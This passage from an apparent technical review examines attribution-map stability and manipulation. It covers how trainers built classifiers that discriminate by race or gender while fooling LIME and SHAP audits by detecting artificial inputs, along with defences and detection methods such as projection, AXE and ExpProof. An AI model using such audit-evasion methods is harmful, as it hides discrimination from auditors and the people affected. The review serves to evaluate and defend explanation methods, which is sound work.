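The same weakness affects methods that don't use gradients. LIME creates random variants of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some features with values from a reference dataset. Many of these artificial inputs don't resemble real data, so a trainer can change the model's predictions on them without affecting its decisions on real inputs.

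Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate on real cases but behave innocuously on inputs that look artificial. They used the datasets COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The biased part of each classifier decided solely by race or, for German Credit, by gender. The table shows the results with a single harmless feature as the decoy.

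| Dataset | LIME: decoy ranked first | SHAP: sensitive feature no longer first | Agreement with the biased classifier, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to mislead LIME made the same decisions as the biased ones on every test case, but those built to mislead SHAP did not. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of their decisions differed, so the trainer hid the discrimination partly by discriminating less. With two decoy features, SHAP still ranked race first in about 30% of cases. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which claims that neither method flagged the sensitive feature for any test case.

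The attack depends on telling real inputs from artificial ones. Slack and colleagues tested detectors of varying quality on COMPAS, measured by F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection. LIME became very vulnerable above a score of about 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector. Classifiers built to mislead LIME did not work against SHAP, so the trainer has to know or guess which method the auditor will use.

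### Projecting the map onto the data surface

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that the trainer can choose freely. Their method estimates the directions of the data surface near the input and keeps only the part of the gradient along them. In the two-feature example, the surface runs along $x_1$, so the projection turns $(f'(x_1), c)$ back into $(f'(x_1), 0)$. In the credit example, the projected map is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the honest and the manipulated model, and gender again accounts for 88% of the total.

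Anders and colleagues estimated the surface in two ways. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the nearest neighbours of a photograph are often very different pictures. For CIFAR-10, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They then approximated the surface using the directions in which the reconstruction moves as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they call estimating the surface expensive and challenging for datasets like ImageNet.

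After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar. Anders and colleagues also trained networks to falsify the projected maps directly, and on Fashion-MNIST these maps were much less similar to the target than unprojected ones. More than doubling the weight on the target did not change this conclusion. They plot the effect but don't give its size in numbers.

A poor estimate of the surface can undo the protection. Suppose an auditor of the credit model estimates the tax rate as 41% instead of 40%. Projecting the manipulated map onto the resulting surface gives about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and gender's share falls from 88% to 7%. The larger the term the trainer added, the more of it remains after projection for the same error.

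The theory also assumes that the two networks agree everywhere on the surface, but testing covers only some points and allows small differences. A tiny ripple in the output along the surface can change the slope a lot. Limiting curvature complements projection by restricting this change. If two scores differ by at most $\eta$ along a long straight line, and the second derivative of their difference is at most $K$, their slopes differ by at most $\sqrt{2\eta K}$. For $\eta = 0.01$, this limit is 2.8 if $K = 400$, but only 0.14 if $K = 1$.

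### Detecting a false explanation

The strongest recent detection result comes from Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Their test, AXE, checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest actually predict the model's decisions:

1. Take the highest-ranked features for a case and ignore the rest.
2. Find the real cases that are most similar in these features.
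3. Predict the model's decision from its decisions on those cases.
4. Repeat this for every case and count how often the prediction is correct.

AXE uses only the model's decisions on real data, which the trainer can't falsify without changing the decisions. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ is always zero and predicts nothing, so an explanation that ranks it first would score badly unless nearly all decisions were the same.

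Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten versions of the attack by Slack and colleagues, using the same three datasets. Explanations that named the sensitive feature scored between 0.96 and 1.00, while those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten tests. Two older measures, which alter features and measure how the output changes, did so in only half of their tests. They rely on the same kind of artificial inputs as LIME and SHAP, so the attack also works on them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the experiment and again finds that AXE always scores the correct explanation higher.

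These were easy cases for AXE because each biased model relied on a single feature, and Rawal and colleagues constructed the competing explanations by hand, each with one feature at the top. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses it. If postcode matched race perfectly, an explanation that ranked postcode first would score as well as one that ranked race first. AXE is designed for tabular data and may not suit images, because a few pixels would rarely predict a photograph's class.

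No known test catches every manipulation. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a result that detecting manipulation is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so a fast method that works in all cases is unlikely to exist. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also notes that detection can't completely eliminate such manipulation in general.

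Cryptography can prevent one kind of fraud, in which a company uses one model for decisions and another for explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the company first commits to a fixed set of weights without revealing them. For each decision, the company then supplies a proof that it computed the LIME explanation correctly from those weights. For networks with only two layers of 16 neurons, producing a proof for standard LIME took up to 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

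The proof does not rule out that the committed model was trained to produce misleading explanations. Such a model would still pass, because the company did compute the explanation from it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and write that preventing it would require a cryptographic proof of the training. Someone would also have to check that the training procedure contains no step designed to falsify the explanations.

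## What a stable map does and does not show

A stable attribution map changes little when the input changes slightly, and a faithful map reflects what the network uses to make its prediction. A map can be perfectly stable without being faithful. For example, if a program ignores the network and displays the same circle for every input, no noise or attack can change the map. Its PCC is always 1, but the user learns nothing from it about any prediction. The edge-highlighting maps that Joo and colleagues got from too strong a cosine criterion came close to this.

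### LRP and the later layers

LRP was the most stable method in the noise tests of Dombrowski and colleagues, with a PCC of 0.91 on the undefended network, compared with 0.32 for the gradient map. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) argues that common versions of LRP largely ignore a network's later layers, although these layers decide between the classes.

Dombrowski and colleagues used the z⁺ rule, which distributes relevance through positive weights only, in every layer except the first. We can write each layer's shares as a matrix without negative entries, and LRP multiplies these matrices from the output to the input. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40% and 60%. The table shows where the relevance ends up.

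| Layers passed | All relevance starts on neuron 1 | All relevance starts on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the starting point hardly matters. If the two neurons stood for two classes, their maps would be almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under fairly mild conditions. The limit is a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. Gradients can avoid this convergence because they also use negative weights. For example, repeatedly multiplying by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. The theorem describes infinitely many layers, so the later layers of a real network can still have some influence. Convergence is also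 slower in convolutional layers, where a neuron passes relevance only to nearby positions.

Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect on 200 images per network, in three ways:

- They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class.
- They replaced the weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the map changed. Adebayo and colleagues had introduced this sanity check in 2018.
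- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, propagated both back, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the later layers can't affect the pattern.

For the methods that converge, the maps for the correct and the random class had an SSIM very close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. The results depend on the LRP rule:

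| LRP rule | How it treats contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺, also written α1β0 | Positive only | Converges, by proof and in the tests |
| α2β1 and α5β4 | Positive ones count more than negative ones | Converge in the tests, α5β4 less strongly on VGG-16 |
| LRP-z | Both signs count equally | Does not converge |
| Composite | LRP-z in fully connected layers, an αβ rule in convolutional ones | Later layers change the strength of regions in VGG-16, but not the detail within them |

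One of the networks had four convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10, like Dombrowski and colleagues' network. Even for that network, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

In a network built from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, LRP-z gives the same map as gradient times input. The undefended CIFAR-10 network is built this way, and gradient times input had a PCC of only 0.44 on it. A version of LRP that takes the later layers into account would therefore have lost most of LRP's lead. The z⁺ map depends mainly on which early neurons are active and how strongly, and these activations probably change more gradually under noise than the gradient does.

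Guided backpropagation, the second most stable method under noise, also failed the tests. Of the methods with modified backpropagation rules, only DeepLIFT passed. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

They suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Users have no correct map to compare with, so they can easily blame the network for a strange explanation. The usual image collections show one object per picture, so users rarely compare maps for two classes. In some applications the problem may not matter much. For example, local details may be enough to explain a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan.

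### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defend these methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that a good map should depend on the network's weights, but argue that the sanity check is a poor way to rank methods.

Their first objection is that the check favours noisy maps. It usually uses SSIM to compare the maps before and after randomisation, and a low SSIM counts as a good result. SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps, which is zero on average if the maps are random noise. Noise therefore scores very well on the check, and gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise.

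They also point out that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, even the output can stay similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated.

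Finally, they blurred parts of images in the order given by each map and measured how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

These objections weaken the sanity check, but not the comparison between two classes, which doesn't change the weights. If a network distinguishes a cat from a dog in the same picture, it must use some information differently for the two scores, and nearly identical maps can't show this. The blurring test may well miss the problem, because in a picture with one object, a map that finds the object will do well even if it would look the same for every class. Binder and colleagues' main LRP example with randomised layers also used a mixture of rules, with LRP-z in the fully connected layers, so it does not test the z⁺ rule on its own.

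*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another interpretation, in which such maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each input. They would then help show what reaches the later layers, but not why the network chose one class over another. Sarpong and Commey list failed sanity checks among the problems that arise when a paper only partly states its choice of method. A stability result for LRP should therefore come with the exact rule used, not just the method's name.

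### What the measures leave out

Even for a faithful method, a stability score can be misleading. PCC ignores scale and offset, and rescaling the maps to sum to 1 doesn't fully solve this. For example, the maps (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.265, 0.255, 0.245, 0.235) both sum to 1 and have a PCC of 1. But in the first map the highest pixel score is four times the lowest, while in the second all four pixels matter about equally.

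A high average PCC doesn't guarantee that the map for any one image is stable, which matters when, for example, a doctor relies on the map for a single patient. LRP's average PCC is 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across the 10,000 test images. Both figures could be the same if 99 images had a PCC of only 0.31 and the others were close to 0.92.

Max-sensitivity reports the largest change in an attribution map across a set of small changes to the image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 such changes per image and first rescales every map to length 1, so that methods with large attribution scores aren't at a disadvantage. It also notes that max-sensitivity is the only metric it examines that was designed to measure robustness instead of correctness. But the largest change found with 50 samples is far smaller than the largest change an attacker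 could find by following derivatives.

Top-$k$ intersection has the opposite problem, because it can make a small change look like a complete failure. If the highest-scoring pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls from 100% to 0%, even though a person looking at the heatmap would hardly notice the change.

### Tolerating small shifts

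*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes maps look more fragile than they are. Its measure, LENS, counts a top pixel as preserved if it lies within $w$ pixels, horizontally and vertically, of a top pixel in the other map. With $w = 0$, LENS is the ordinary top-$k$ intersection.

In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the top-$k$ attack of Ghorbani and colleagues reduced the ordinary overlap between the original and attacked integrated-gradients maps to near 40%. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised the measured overlap to over 90%, so much of the damage in those tests consisted of very small shifts.

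The next table shows their results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and random changes to ImageNet pictures. For the last column, they selected top pixels that are not close to each other, to cover more of the image.

| Attribution method | Exact overlap | Within three pixels | Within three pixels, spread-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 38% | 79% | 83% |
| Gradient times input | 33% | 78% | 87% |
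| Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% | 84% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| LRP | 10% | 25% | 75% |

LRP is the least stable method here, although it was the most stable in the noise test of Dombrowski and colleagues. The two comparisons use different networks, images and measures, and possibly different LRP rules, so neither ranking holds in general.

The higher numbers are partly automatic, since a wider tolerance can never lower the score. "Within three pixels" means a window of 7 × 7 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random over a 227 × 227 image, their windows would cover about 62% of it, so an unrelated map would also score about 62%. If the pixels were spread out so that their windows overlapped less, the windows could cover up to 95%. The values in the last column may therefore be no better than chance. The results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which use a tolerance of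 one pixel, are better evidence, although the 100 top pixels and their neighbours also cover much of such a small image.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of maps for photographs of flowers, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-$k$ intersection. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreement with top-$k$ intersection. The 70% include people who found the two maps different but both relatable to the image, and people who preferred the map of the altered image, so the survey doesn't show that 70% saw no important change.

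When they rewrote the attack to lower LENS directly, it became less effective, even as measured by LENS. They conclude that attacking such a measure may require fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a stronger attack, a high LENS score under the original attack is weak evidence of worst-case stability.

In a related method, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over its window and prove that this never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. The path bound for gradient maps therefore also holds for the averaged maps.

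They also conclude that adversarial training makes maps more stable on small datasets but not on large ones. In their ImageNet test with random changes, adversarial training lowered the exact overlap of gradient maps from 38% to 17%, though it raised DeepLIFT's from 29% to 56%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept far more of its top pixels under a deliberate attack than an ordinary one did.

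### Taking the network's output into account

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the choice of inputs rather than the measure. A network can treat two images differently even when they look alike to a person, and the attribution method is then not at fault for producing different maps. In one of their examples, random changes of up to 0.05 per colour value altered the predicted class about half the time.

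They call an input $\tilde{x}$ similar to $x$ only if both the images and the scores of the predicted class are close:

$$|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \rho.$$

Here $\delta$ and $\rho$ are numbers that limit the two differences. Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of similar inputs:

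$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\|h(x) - h(\tilde{x})\|\big].$$

A lower value means a more stable method. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained separately for each image, produces the similar inputs. Its generator creates images from random numbers, and its discriminator learns to tell them from about 1,500 copies of the original, so the generator learns to imitate the original. Two further terms in the generator's loss concern the class score and the predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

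Kiourti and colleagues compared about eight attribution methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network well and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the two networks reached 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy. An older sensitivity measure, which looks for similar inputs among the training images, ranked the methods differently for the two networks. Integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the badly trained one, and guided backpropagation fell from third place to last place on the X-rays. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

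They take this consistency as a sign that OSR measures the attribution method and not the network. A simpler explanation for the stable order could be that some methods always produce larger scores than others. OSR as defined uses the plain distance between maps, so a method that divides all its scores by 100 gets a value 100 times lower.

The limit on the output is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high $\delta$, using 5 in their examples. If the score of the predicted class falls by 5 and the other scores stay the same, its probability can drop from 99.9% to 87%. The targeted attack of 2019 was stricter, because it kept the probabilities of all classes almost constant. The generator's loss, as printed, works against the definition by pushing the outputs apart, because its score term is largest when the score hasn't fallen and reaches zero only once the score has fallen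 by $\delta$.

They also measured fidelity by setting random groups of features to a baseline value and checking whether the drop in the class score matched the group's total in the map. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but more faithful. Stability alone is therefore not a good basis for choosing a method, but the result doesn't prove a general trade-off, because the fidelity test suits some methods better than others. Integrated gradients is designed to divide up the change in score from a baseline, which is close to what the test measures. SmoothGrad averages sensitivities, and a feature can have a high sensitivity but contribute little to the score.

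### A faulty explanation or an unstable network

These disagreements stem from a dispute over what an unstable map means. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, consider it critical that explanations withstand even infinitesimal changes to the input. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a COVID prediction from a chest X-ray, where a change nobody can see should not alter the map much. On this view, an explanation should tell a person why the model made a prediction, so if the image looks the same and the prediction is the same, the reasons should be too.

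Kiourti and colleagues want to distinguish wrong explanations from accurate explanations of badly trained networks. They think a changed map may be accurate because the network's behaviour has changed too. This happens in the two-neuron ReLU network, where raising the second feature by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.007 at $P$ and raises it by 0.007 at $Q$. The gradient map has the correct sign at both points, and any map that gave the feature the same sign at both would be wrong at one of them.

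The same example shows that OSR doesn't fully separate the two cases. $P$ and $Q$ are close together and have the same output, so they count as similar unless $\rho$ is very small. OSR would then count the change in the gradient map as a weakness of the method, even though the change correctly reflects that the two inputs have equal scores for different reasons.

For gradient maps, the second view is right by definition, because a derivative describes the network's response at one point. But most users want to know which features matter over a wider range. Moving the second feature from −0.2 to 0.2 while the first stays at 0.05 produces no net change in the score. The gradient map at either point would mislead a user asking about this range, even though both maps are correct.

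The two views lead to different remedies. If the map is faulty, smoothing it is a reasonable repair that works on a network already in use and leaves its predictions unchanged. If the map is correct, smoothing hides a real property of the network, and the smoothed map describes a different function, as we saw with β-smoothing. Retraining with weight decay, softplus or a Hessian penalty then makes more sense, because it changes the behaviour that the map shows.

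Retraining a network doesn't help explain decisions the old one already made. A bank that refused a loan last year has to explain the model it used then, and a more stable successor may rely on different features. The bank could show how much the old model's map varies under small changes to the application, or provide a smoothed map and state the range it averages over. SmoothGrad, for instance, estimates the gradient of the network's output averaged over noise, so its map is accurate if the user knows it describes that average.

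A correct map also does not protect someone from an attack. If an attacker has altered a tissue image, the pathologist may take the biopsy in the wrong place even though the map correctly describes the network's response to that image.
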